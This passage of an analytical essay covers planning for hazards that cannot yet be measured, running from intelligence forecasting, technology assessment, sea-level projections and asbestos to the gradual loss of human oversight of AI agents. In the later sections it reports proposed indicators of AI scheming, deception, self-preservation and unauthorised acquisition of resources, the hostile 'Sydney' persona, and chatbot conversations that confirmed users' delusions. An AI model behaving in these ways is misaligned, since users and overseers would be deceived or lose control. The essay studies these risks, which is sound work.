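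The Canadian analysts' main error was underconfidence. An underconfident analyst might assign a 75% probability to events that happen 90% of the time. The tendency was stronger for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy. Friedman found severe overconfidence among the officials he surveyed, but those officials were answering quick questions, while the Canadian analysts were writing reports on regions they knew.

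The result gives some reason to trust the expert judgement that a loose indicator requirement accepts. However, it comes from one unit and, like results from other graded forecasts, covers only outcomes that someone could determine.

Agencies also teach structured techniques meant to protect analysts from their own biases. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. Analysts list every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each item fits each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most support. On Iran, restraint by the Shah would have fitted both "he is in control" and "he cannot decide what to do", so it would have done little to help analysts choose between them.

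Trials of the technique have been disappointing. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues tested it on 24 people for confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. They found that it reduced the bias only among those with no professional experience of analysis. In 2019, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Those trained in it skipped some of the steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent.

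Mandel and colleagues reported in 2018 that analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than a comparison group. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. A planning office could do the same with its experts' estimates at almost no cost.

These trials were small, and their tasks were simpler than a real investigation. They give little reason to trust this way of considering alternatives, but they don't show that doing so is useless in general. New techniques still appear without such tests. *Combating Surprise*, an article on the CIA's website, proposes one that maps the steps leading to a future event, and bases it on past successes, reviews of failures and the author's experience.

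### The end of Global Trends

For more than two decades, the U.S. National Intelligence Council also published *Global Trends*, a narrative report on the coming decades. It came out every four years and described how forces such as climate change and migration might shape the future. The 2008 edition raised the possibility that a new respiratory pandemic would emerge before 2025. A public report of this kind could discuss slow changes that did not belong in a daily briefing.

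In August 2025, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the Global Trends series, and rejected its draft of the next edition. Her office's *Fact Sheet* said that the draft violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards" and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities, but did not specify which standards. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the series ever had a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials suspected that the draft's treatment of climate change was the problem.

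Outsiders cannot judge the accusation without the draft, but the dispute shows a weakness in standards that rely on judgement. Unless an official has to publish her reasons, she can reject an unwelcome narrative for poor tradecraft as easily as MACV rejected the irregulars for lack of hard intelligence. In 2025 a Senate committee proposed a partial safeguard. *Senate Report 119-51* describes a bill that would require a yearly survey of intelligence staff about the objectivity of their analysis.

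*US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reported that the CIA stopped co-writing other assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025. The CIA had resumed work on some of them by November 2026, after Gabbard's resignation in June. The public assessment that remains, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), has a section on AI but covers threats "primarily during the next year", which leaves little room for a change that takes a decade.

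## Cases from technology and environmental assessment

Congress closed its own office for studying the slow effects of new technology thirty years before the US government closed the group that wrote *Global Trends*. *Technology assessment* means working out what a technology is likely to do to society, including effects its makers never intended, while lawmakers still have time to act. Technology assessors and the environmental scientists who advise governments have long argued about effects that nobody can count. These arguments have led to a theory of why institutions ignore norm shifts, and they include a case in which scientists left a hazard out of a headline figure because they could not model it.

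### An office that looked for side effects

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to supply "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it. For each study, the staff gathered a panel of experts and interested groups such as companies and unions, wrote a draft, sent it to outside reviewers, and published policy options without recommending any of them. OTA had produced about 750 studies by 1995.

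The Office of Technology Assessment did not require indicators before studying a trend. *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987) examined how employers used computers to monitor office workers, and discussed privacy, dignity and stress as well as productivity. The office could study such subjects because its work usually began with a request from a congressional committee. Political interest was, in effect, the admission standard. The office could therefore consider effects that nobody could count, but it was unlikely to study a trend that no committee chair cared about.

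In 1995, a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year. The majority wanted to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. Critics had complained that some of the office's studies arrived too late to influence the debate. But when assessors start earlier, the effects they want to study may not have appeared yet.

### The Collingridge dilemma

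The British scholar David Collingridge described why technology is hard to control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are clear, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol was one of his examples. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. Carmakers then designed engines that depended on it, and refineries planned their output around it. Governments that later wanted to remove the lead had to wait for new cars and refinery equipment. The example doesn't fit the theory exactly, because several public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925. They foresaw the harm but had no figures on how small doses affected the public.

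Requiring an indicator makes the dilemma worse, because researchers usually build one only after a technology is in wide use. Suppose it would cost companies $10 million to start recording now which of their AI agents' actions a person checked, and $200 million to start after they had built thousands of systems without such records. Since 5% of $200 million is $10 million, requiring the records now is cheaper on average if the chance that the government will eventually need them is above 5%. Counting the harm done in the meantime would lower that threshold. But if the government imposed such rules when the chance was exactly 5%, nineteen out of twenty would prove useless on average, and the savings from the other one would only cover the cost of all twenty.

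Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and policies that they could correct later, rather than try harder to forecast. Mistakes would then be easier to find and reverse. A company could apply this to AI agents by keeping some staff who can still do the work by hand. The advice helps with unmeasured trends because a planner can often judge how hard a change would be to undo before anyone can say how likely it is. However, a company that has stopped checking its agents may not notice the mistakes it needs to correct.

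### Soft impacts

*Risk and Soft Impacts* (Swierstra and te Molder, 2012) offers the closest existing theory of how planners come to exclude norm shifts. It distinguishes "hard" impacts, such as damage to health, safety or the environment, from "soft" impacts on people's habits, roles, identities and morals. It argues that officials and engineers take hard impacts seriously and tend to dismiss soft ones as subjective or emotional.

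One example is a possible pill for coeliac disease, intended to let patients eat the gluten they otherwise have to avoid for life. In online discussions, patients had reservations about the idea. They had built a way of life around the diet, and worried about how the pill would affect that way of life and their sense of who they were. A clinical trial would record side effects such as a rash or a headache, but not these concerns.

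The other example is the wish for "natural" food. Swierstra and te Molder found that experts saw no need for public debate about this wish because they treated it as a private and mistaken preference. The experts may have been right that natural food is no safer, but a shopper can care about how food is produced without believing that natural food is safer.

*Risk and Soft Impacts* bases the distinction between hard and soft impacts on how people evaluate an impact, how they estimate it and what they think causes it. The table applies these three criteria to the suspected fall in human checking of AI agents.

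| Question | Hard impact | Soft impact | Less human checking of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it bad? | Nearly everyone agrees that it is | People disagree on moral grounds | Some people see lost oversight, others see time saved |
| How large is it? | Experts can count or calculate it | Experts can mostly only describe it | Researchers have proxies, and they conflict |
| What causes it? | The technology, fairly directly | The technology and its users together | Agents do more work, and managers choose not to check it |

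Swierstra and te Molder trace this preference to the way people argue in liberal societies with many competing moral views, not to careless officials. Citizens disagree about how to live, so governments stick to harms that everyone recognises and leave the rest to private choice. Citing figures helps officials appear neutral. People also tend to see technology as a tool and hold users responsible for what they do with it. Each of these habits is reasonable on its own, but together they leave officials very little room to consider a shift in norms.

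If the theory is right, a better indicator would help less than its supporters hope. Suppose a survey proved that people now check 34% of agents' actions, down from 50%. An official could accept the figure and still reply that companies may check as little as they like, and that nobody has shown the change to be bad. Governments have counted marriages and divorces for generations without agreeing on what, if anything, to do about them. OpenAI and the EU create a similar obstacle by tying hazards to a model's capabilities.

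The evidence for the theory comes from two debates about food and medicine. These can show how experts dismiss a soft impact, but not how often they do it or whether they dismiss soft impacts more often than equally serious hard ones.

### Whether disputed harms should drive policy

Many people would defend the preference for hard impacts. If citizens disagree about whether a change is harmful, an official who plans against it is taking sides, and may be spending public money to protect the habits of her own generation. When the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, critics feared the technique would damage the family and turn children into products. Most people in Britain and the United States now regard it as ordinary medicine, and a government that had acted on those fears would have left many couples childless.

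People's current approval of the technique can be evidence that the shift in norms was harmless, even if they approve because their norms have shifted. If later approval never counted as evidence, warnings about norm shifts would be impossible to refute.

The objection is much stronger against regulation than against monitoring or research, since an official who asks how many companies still train people to do the work by hand is not telling anyone how to live. It also applies less to loss of oversight than to most soft impacts, such as changes in how people feel about AI companions, because losing the habit of oversight could lead to harms that nobody disputes, such as a failed payment system.

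Governments sometimes act on effects that are both disputed and impossible to measure. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. The committee could not have determined by experiment what an embryo is owed, so it held an inquiry, listened to people who disagreed, and chose a limit that scientists could follow. Parliament had to decide because scientists needed to know what they were allowed to do. No similar need forces a decision when thousands of teams gradually check less of their AI agents' work.

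### The ice left out of the sea-level range

Scientists can set an effect aside even when everyone agrees that it would be harmful. In its fourth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC 2007), which reviews climate research for governments, projected that the sea would be 18 to 59 cm higher in the 2090s than at the end of the twentieth century. That range covered six emissions scenarios and the uncertainty within each, but it excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", as noted in the heading above the figures.

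Glaciers that carry ice from Greenland and Antarctica to the sea had recently sped up. Researchers could measure how much ice the two regions were losing, but the IPCC noted that nobody yet had models of the key processes that could make the glaciers flow much faster. Researchers therefore had an indicator of ice loss but no accepted way to project it.

The IPCC described the possible contribution from faster ice flow in words because its ranges for sea-level rise left it out. If ice flow increased in step with temperature, it would add 10 to 20 cm to the upper ends of the ranges. The IPCC said it could not exclude larger values, and that scientists understood too little to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

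In a 2007 post on RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, Stefan Rahmstorf explained how the panel reached the figures. For the highest-emission scenario, the best estimates were 28 cm from seawater expanding as it warms, 12 cm from mountain glaciers, and −3 cm from the balance of snowfall and melting on the ice sheets. The panel then added 3 cm for faster ice flow, assuming the flow would stay at its 1993–2003 rate for the rest of the century, which brought the total to 40 cm. Rahmstorf thought this assumption had no scientific basis, and objected that the table mixed a guess with much more reliable estimates.

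Many journalists took the new range as good news, but the main change since the previous assessment, in 2001, was that scientists had become less sure about the ice. The 2001 upper limit was 88 cm, so the danger appeared to have shrunk by a third. But 18 of those 88 cm were an allowance for uncertainty about land ice. Part of it covered changes in ice flow, which the panel now discussed separately in the text. Without the allowance, the old limit was 70 cm. RealClimate subtracts another 5 cm because the new projections ended about five years earlier, and 3 cm because they used a narrower confidence interval. On a comparable basis, the limit had fallen from about 62 cm to 59 cm.

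The German delegation, which included Rahmstorf, had proposed removing the ice-flow estimate from the table and discussing it only in the text. That would have lowered the headline figures slightly but made clear what they left out. No other delegation supported the idea, and the panel's authors objected, partly because they could not recalculate the numbers quickly. Rahmstorf's own rough corrections would add 20 cm or more for the ice and about 15 cm for stronger warming, raising the upper limit to at least 94 cm. He also pointed out that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003 when the measured rise was 1.8 mm a year.

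The panel's choice to exclude the ice was defensible, because a made-up range might have been no better than the American estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons, and the panel stated the exclusion in the heading. But Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, point out that tables and figures get more attention than the surrounding text, both during drafting and after publication. American officials had likewise remembered the total in the Vietnam estimate and forgotten the paragraphs about the irregulars.

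In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned of a "threat of disaster" from the West Antarctic ice sheet, and admitted that nobody could tell whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Kopp and colleagues found that the first three IPCC assessments left rapid ice changes out of their tables because the authors considered them unlikely. By 2007 this consensus had broken down. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, attribute the breakdown partly to new observations and partly to how the panel chose its authors and how they worked together. An expert panel may therefore decline to give a number for social reasons as well as scientific ones.

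Some planners with a lot to lose did not rely on the headline range for sea-level rise. In 2008 a Dutch government committee advised planning for a rise of 65 to 130 cm by 2100, including the sinking of the land. The following year, British scientists published an extreme scenario of 93 to 190 cm for planners who wanted to test their defences.

### How later reports treated the ice

By 2013, models had improved enough for the IPCC to include rapid changes in ice flow in its main range of projected sea-level rise. It still described the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet in words, but this time it gave a rough limit, judging with medium confidence that a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century.

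| Report | Headline range for the end of the century | Treatment of rapid ice flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | A small allowance for Greenland and none for an Antarctic collapse |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm | Held at the 1993–2003 rate, with possible increases described in words |
| 2013 | 26–82 cm | Included, except for an Antarctic collapse, which had a rough limit in words |
| 2021 | 28–101 cm | Included, with a separate storyline for ice-sheet instability |

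The ranges are not strictly comparable, because the reports used different dates and emission scenarios.

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave two projections of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. The first, 63 to 101 cm, was based on processes in which the panel had at least medium confidence. The second added low-confidence evidence from expert judgement and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse into the sea, which raised the upper end to 160 cm. Kopp and colleagues explain the method, which keeps several competing probability distributions and reports the lowest and highest values they give. The gap between those values shows how much the experts disagree, which an average would hide.

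The panel also described a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which the ice sheets could become unstable, and gave a size for the resulting rise but no precise probability. RealClimate quotes the panel as writing that a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. The panel drew the storyline as a dashed line on the main sea-level chart, so a reader who looked only at the chart would see the possible rise that scientists could not model well, which a reader of the 2007 table might have missed.

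It is still too early to tell whether the 2007 table wrongly excluded a serious hazard. The 2021 report's *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, put recent sea-level rise at 3.7 mm a year, up from 1.9 mm in 1971–2006. At that rate, the sea would rise 37 cm in a century, well within the 2007 range. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* found that the 2013 projections matched the observations so far.

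Evidence on high-end sea-level rise has moved in both directions. A 2016 study of ice cliffs, described in Quanta Magazine, made rapid ice retreat seem far more likely, and van de Wal and co-authors (2022) estimated a high-end rise of up to 1.6 m by 2100. Later modelling, announced by Dartmouth College in SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024), found a rapid collapse of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier this century highly unlikely. Coastal planners had to keep building during this time, so they needed a way to use the warnings before anyone knew whether they were right.

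### A century of warnings about asbestos

The European Environment Agency, which advises the EU and its member states, has published two collections of warnings that governments acted on too late. The first, from 2001, had 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The second, from 2013, is longer.

Asbestos is the best-known case. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* opens with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. Deane had seen the injuries and could point to a plausible cause, but she had not counted the victims. The Factory Department considered the problem in 1911 and again in 1917, and found too little evidence to justify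 further action.

In 1930, British government doctors examined 363 asbestos workers and found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them. The government introduced dust controls the next year, but they covered only some factories and inspectors enforced them poorly. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in 1934 that people had "badly missed" chances to discover and prevent the disease. Richard Doll showed in 1955 that asbestos workers had a high risk of lung cancer. In 1998, Britain decided to ban white asbestos, the last type in common use, and the EU followed a year later.

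Asbestos is strong evidence that waiting for an indicator can lead to deaths, because officials waited 32 years after Deane's report and then acted within a year of getting one. But Britain took another 67 years to decide to ban white asbestos, and by then the hazard had been measured many times. About two-thirds of the delay therefore came after the indicator existed. As with tobacco and fossil fuels, an indicator requirement cannot explain that part. Industry opposition, weak enforcement and the long gap between breathing in the dust and falling ill explain it better.

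The agency chose its cases because they had ended badly. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that every case in the first volume was a real hazard on which governments had failed to act in time. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but received none they considered suitable. Like the famous intelligence failures, these cases cannot show what share of warnings deserves attention.

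### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to fill this gap in the second volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators overreacted. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real.

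| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Only four cases, about 5%, met the definition. Besides swine flu, they were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to approve food irradiation, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that returned in a milder form.

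The swine flu scare of 1976 shows how much harm a false alarm can do. Early that year, a new strain infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, 107 cases of the disease had been reported, including six deaths.

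The programme, compensation and legal costs came to roughly $220 million, according to Hansen and Tickner's figures. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion and about 33,000 lives. If the vaccine could have prevented half of that economic loss, the programme would have been justified under the earlier formula, *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*), at any probability above about 10%. Experts in 1976 had reason to think the probability was higher, because they believed that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, so the decision could have been reasonable even though it turned out to be a false alarm.

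One adviser suggested the cheaper option of making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The head of the disease control agency rejected this because distribution would take too long. Stockpiling would have admitted the possible epidemic into planning to a lesser degree, and would have spared the people whom the vaccine harmed.

These false alarms were based on data. Saccharin did cause bladder cancer in rats, and the mistake was to treat rats as a good proxy for people. Doctors had identified the flu virus in patients. Both alarms would probably have met an indicator requirement.

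### What the review can and cannot measure

Hansen and Tickner's figures do not support their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards. They found that four of 88 accusations against regulators were sound, which suggests that the critics were often wrong. To estimate how often regulators were wrong, they would have needed to start with a list of the warnings that regulators acted on, since many unnecessary rules may never have attracted a critic, and regulators may have handled many other warnings well.

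Even the count of four false alarms depends on strict definitions. A planner who pays for studies of a hazard has admitted it into planning, so the 11 alarms that never led to regulation could also count as false, which would raise the share to 17%. If all 32 unsettled cases also proved harmless, the share would reach 53%. Scientists can rarely show with confidence that something is harmless, so a doubtful alarm is much more likely to be classed as unsettled than as false.

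Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier account of the same review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argued that it called some risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The review's list of cases gives his complaint some support, since it classifies the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American food regulators generally recognise it as safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that people could check the classifications.

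A less biased sample gives a very different result. The sociologist Allan Mazur revisited 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that the researcher Edward Lawless had collected by 1977, before the truth of many of the warnings was known. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. That is a false alarm rate of 42%, although with so few cases the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

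Mazur's result is encouraging for planners because it means fewer than one false alarm for each valid warning, compared with two in the earlier illustrative calculation. He also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more than twice as likely to be true as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that received more publicity were no more or less likely to be true. Officials could use the source of a warning to help judge it before anyone has measured the hazard. This rule would sometimes fail badly. Rachel Carson, for example, warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer, not as a scientist at a research institution.

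Lawless chose warnings that had become public controversies, so his sample omits ones that nobody noticed. Like the European collections, it also consists almost entirely of hazards to health and the environment, because researchers can eventually count the sick and the dead and decide who was right. A norm shift that people still disagree about fifty years later would not appear in either source as a missed hazard or a false alarm.

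## Attempts to measure loss of oversight and norm shifts

Mazur could score old warnings about health and the environment because someone eventually counted the illnesses and deaths. Nobody keeps a comparable count of people who have stopped checking AI systems. Since 2025, researchers have tried to explain how a loss of oversight could happen and to measure parts of it. Their measurements are useful, but most cover something narrower than the hazard that worries them.

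### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a slow loss of control. It starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voting and boycotts are visible forms of influence, but most of people's influence is silent: companies pay wages to get work done, and workers spend those wages on things they want. For over a century, about 60% of American economic output has gone to labour.

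If AI does the work more cheaply, that influence weakens. A company that keeps people checking every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Skills can also decline before any machine replaces them. An employer who expects automatic review to be good enough in two years has little reason to train a reviewer now, and the resulting shortage makes automatic review harder to refuse.

Governments face similar incentives. A state that taxes the profits of AI companies depends less on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues add that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its population, and that automated forces would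 remove this limit.

Their account of culture comes closest to a theory of norm shifts. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems could spread ideas without that limit. A small example is "Sydney", a hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. People can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of prompting.

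Attempts to protect people in one area can leave them exposed in another. For example, if the state supports citizens who have lost their wages, those citizens rely on a government that no longer needs them.

The theory also explains why familiar indicators could miss the change. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while making a shrinking share of decisions, so economic growth looks healthy throughout. In a simplified model they adapt from economists, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. An official tracking wages would therefore see improvement until quite late.

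### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. The professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

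He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' fear that the loss would be "global and permanent". The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Countries with such different institutions would probably not follow the same path at the same speed.

Jedlička's critique shows that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable, but not that resistance would succeed. He concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance also needs a grievance, and while someone who loses a job knows it, an employee who no longer has to read an agent's work may be glad. His objection is therefore stronger against the economic part of the theory than against a gradual loss of oversight at work.

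A planner who tracks only signs of decline will find only decline, so any set of indicators should probably also cover evidence in the other direction. That evidence would include union contracts that require human review, or customers who pay extra for it.

Jedlička also points out that beliefs about a trend can alter it, as when a false rumour causes a run on a sound bank. Publishing a figure on human checking could likewise change how much checking happens. Employers who read that checking has fallen might restore it, or conclude they can safely stop because everyone else has.

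### Deciding what to count

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely read or watched material AI produces. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can still understand it.

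They acknowledge that these measures lack an external reference point, because there is no society with a known amount of human influence to compare others with. They also leave open how to tell helpful AI from AI that displaces people's influence. A simple count of AI decisions would treat a system that reorders stationery the same as one that chooses which factory to close.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control seldom define "control", and usually mean control of an AI system. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

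The definition affects what gets measured. Chin and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal for seven indicators of loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that generalise wrongly from training, and drift in the model's behaviour. Like OpenAI's levels for loss of control, all seven describe the AI system, so they would not detect whether a company's staff were forgetting how to do their jobs.

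Chin and colleagues also describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail when information is slow or coarse. The obvious indicator for the running example, the share of agents' actions that people check, doesn't account for delay. An employee who reads the log the next morning may find a mistake too late to stop it, but that check counts the same as one made before the action.

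### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt at measurement so far. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for *situational disempowerment*, defined as holding inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values.

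Those values rarely appear in a transcript, so they measured the potential for disempowerment instead. They distinguished three kinds:

- *Reality distortion*, in which the AI could lead someone to false beliefs. In severe cases it confirmed users' delusions that intelligence services or relatives were persecuting them.
- *Value judgement distortion*, in which someone hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking it to decide whether a partner is "toxic".
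- *Action distortion*, in which someone lets the AI make or carry out personal decisions, for example by sending its romantic messages word for word.

A small Claude model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, and a larger one rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

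The researchers found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Reality distortion was the most common kind, at 0.076%, and the other two kinds each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1% of conversations. They estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

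This potential had visibly become real in some conversations. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and to have taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. A typical expression of regret, after sending a message Claude had drafted, was "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a probable lower bound, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

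The decimals overstate the precision of the ratings. The larger model came within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but random guessing on the four-level scale would do so 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the correct answer. The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues present the results as a broad picture and warn against treating them as precise estimates.

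### The rise during 2025

A single week of data cannot show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

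The cause of the increase is unclear. It came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, whereas a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users also talked more about risky subjects such as relationships, but the rates rose within those subjects too.

The people who left ratings may have changed. In an invented example, users rate 10,000 conversations, of which 300 are worrying and 4,000 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model halves the complaints and changes nothing else, the total falls to 8,000 and the worrying share rises from 3% to 3.75%, although the number of worrying conversations is still 300.

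People may also have become more comfortable telling an AI about their troubles. That would be a norm shift, and perhaps an important one, but the study could not distinguish it from a change in who left ratings. The figures justify continued monitoring but are too ambiguous to show that Claude was making people less independent.

### What the measurement left out

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both the theory of gradual disempowerment and the study of Claude conversations, so the difference between the two does not come from a misunderstanding. The researchers wrote that they were interested in every form of disempowerment but chose the situational form because they could study it. The table shows how each practical choice narrowed the subject.

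| Choice | Main reason | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals instead of institutions | Easier to study | People's collective influence over the economy, culture and the state |
| One conversation at a time | Privacy | Dependence that builds up over months |
| Potential instead of actual harm | Values rarely appear in a transcript | What most users went on to do |
| Personal decisions instead of technical tasks | Technical tasks seemed less relevant | Staff who accept an agent's code unread |
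| Consumer conversations with Claude | Available data | Business accounts and other companies' chatbots |

Each choice was sensible, and Sharma and colleagues counted something close to a soft impact, which officials often assume is impossible. But together the choices excluded nearly all of the running example. Someone who lets an agent rewrite a payment system without reading the changes would probably be rated "none" for action distortion, because the scale assigns that rating to help with technical tasks.

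The researchers also do not treat every loss of skill as disempowering. Their example is a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. That is reasonable for one traveller, but a society may still want some people who can navigate when the satellites fail, and no analysis of single conversations would show that such people were becoming too few.

Measuring one part of a hazard can weaken the case for attending to the rest. An official who applies an indicator requirement could read "fewer than one in a thousand" conversations, decide that disempowerment has now been measured, and look no further. Sharma and colleagues say that the society-wide loss could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, so a low rate in conversations is very weak evidence that the larger hazard is small.

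### Attention and skill

Experiments on automation bias come closer to measuring oversight at work, because they test whether people notice an AI system's mistakes. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A company could therefore weaken oversight just by letting reviewers approve a suggestion with one click but making them fill in a form to reject it.

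Checking also requires skill, which people may lose if they stop practising. Bengio and colleagues cite a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

This is some of the best available evidence that people become worse at a task once AI helps them with it, which is one link in the theory. But the study did not randomly assign doctors, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It also measured how well the doctors worked without AI, so patients might still have been better off overall if the AI was on for most procedures.

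In a newer experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers were randomly assigned to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

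The experiment supports the worry that recruits may never learn to judge an agent's work, but it covered only one short task. These studies show that oversight can decline in particular conditions. Planners need repeated observations of ordinary work to know whether oversight is declining across an economy.

### Proxies for oversight at work

Programming supplies most of those observations, because programmers' tools keep records. Each available figure captures a different part of what a good reviewer does.

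| Proxy | Reading | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written changes with no recorded review | About 61% in popular projects | Whether anyone left a trace | Silent reading, and approval without reading |
| Rounds of review | 11.8% more for AI-generated code | Effort on the changes people discuss | Changes nobody looks at |
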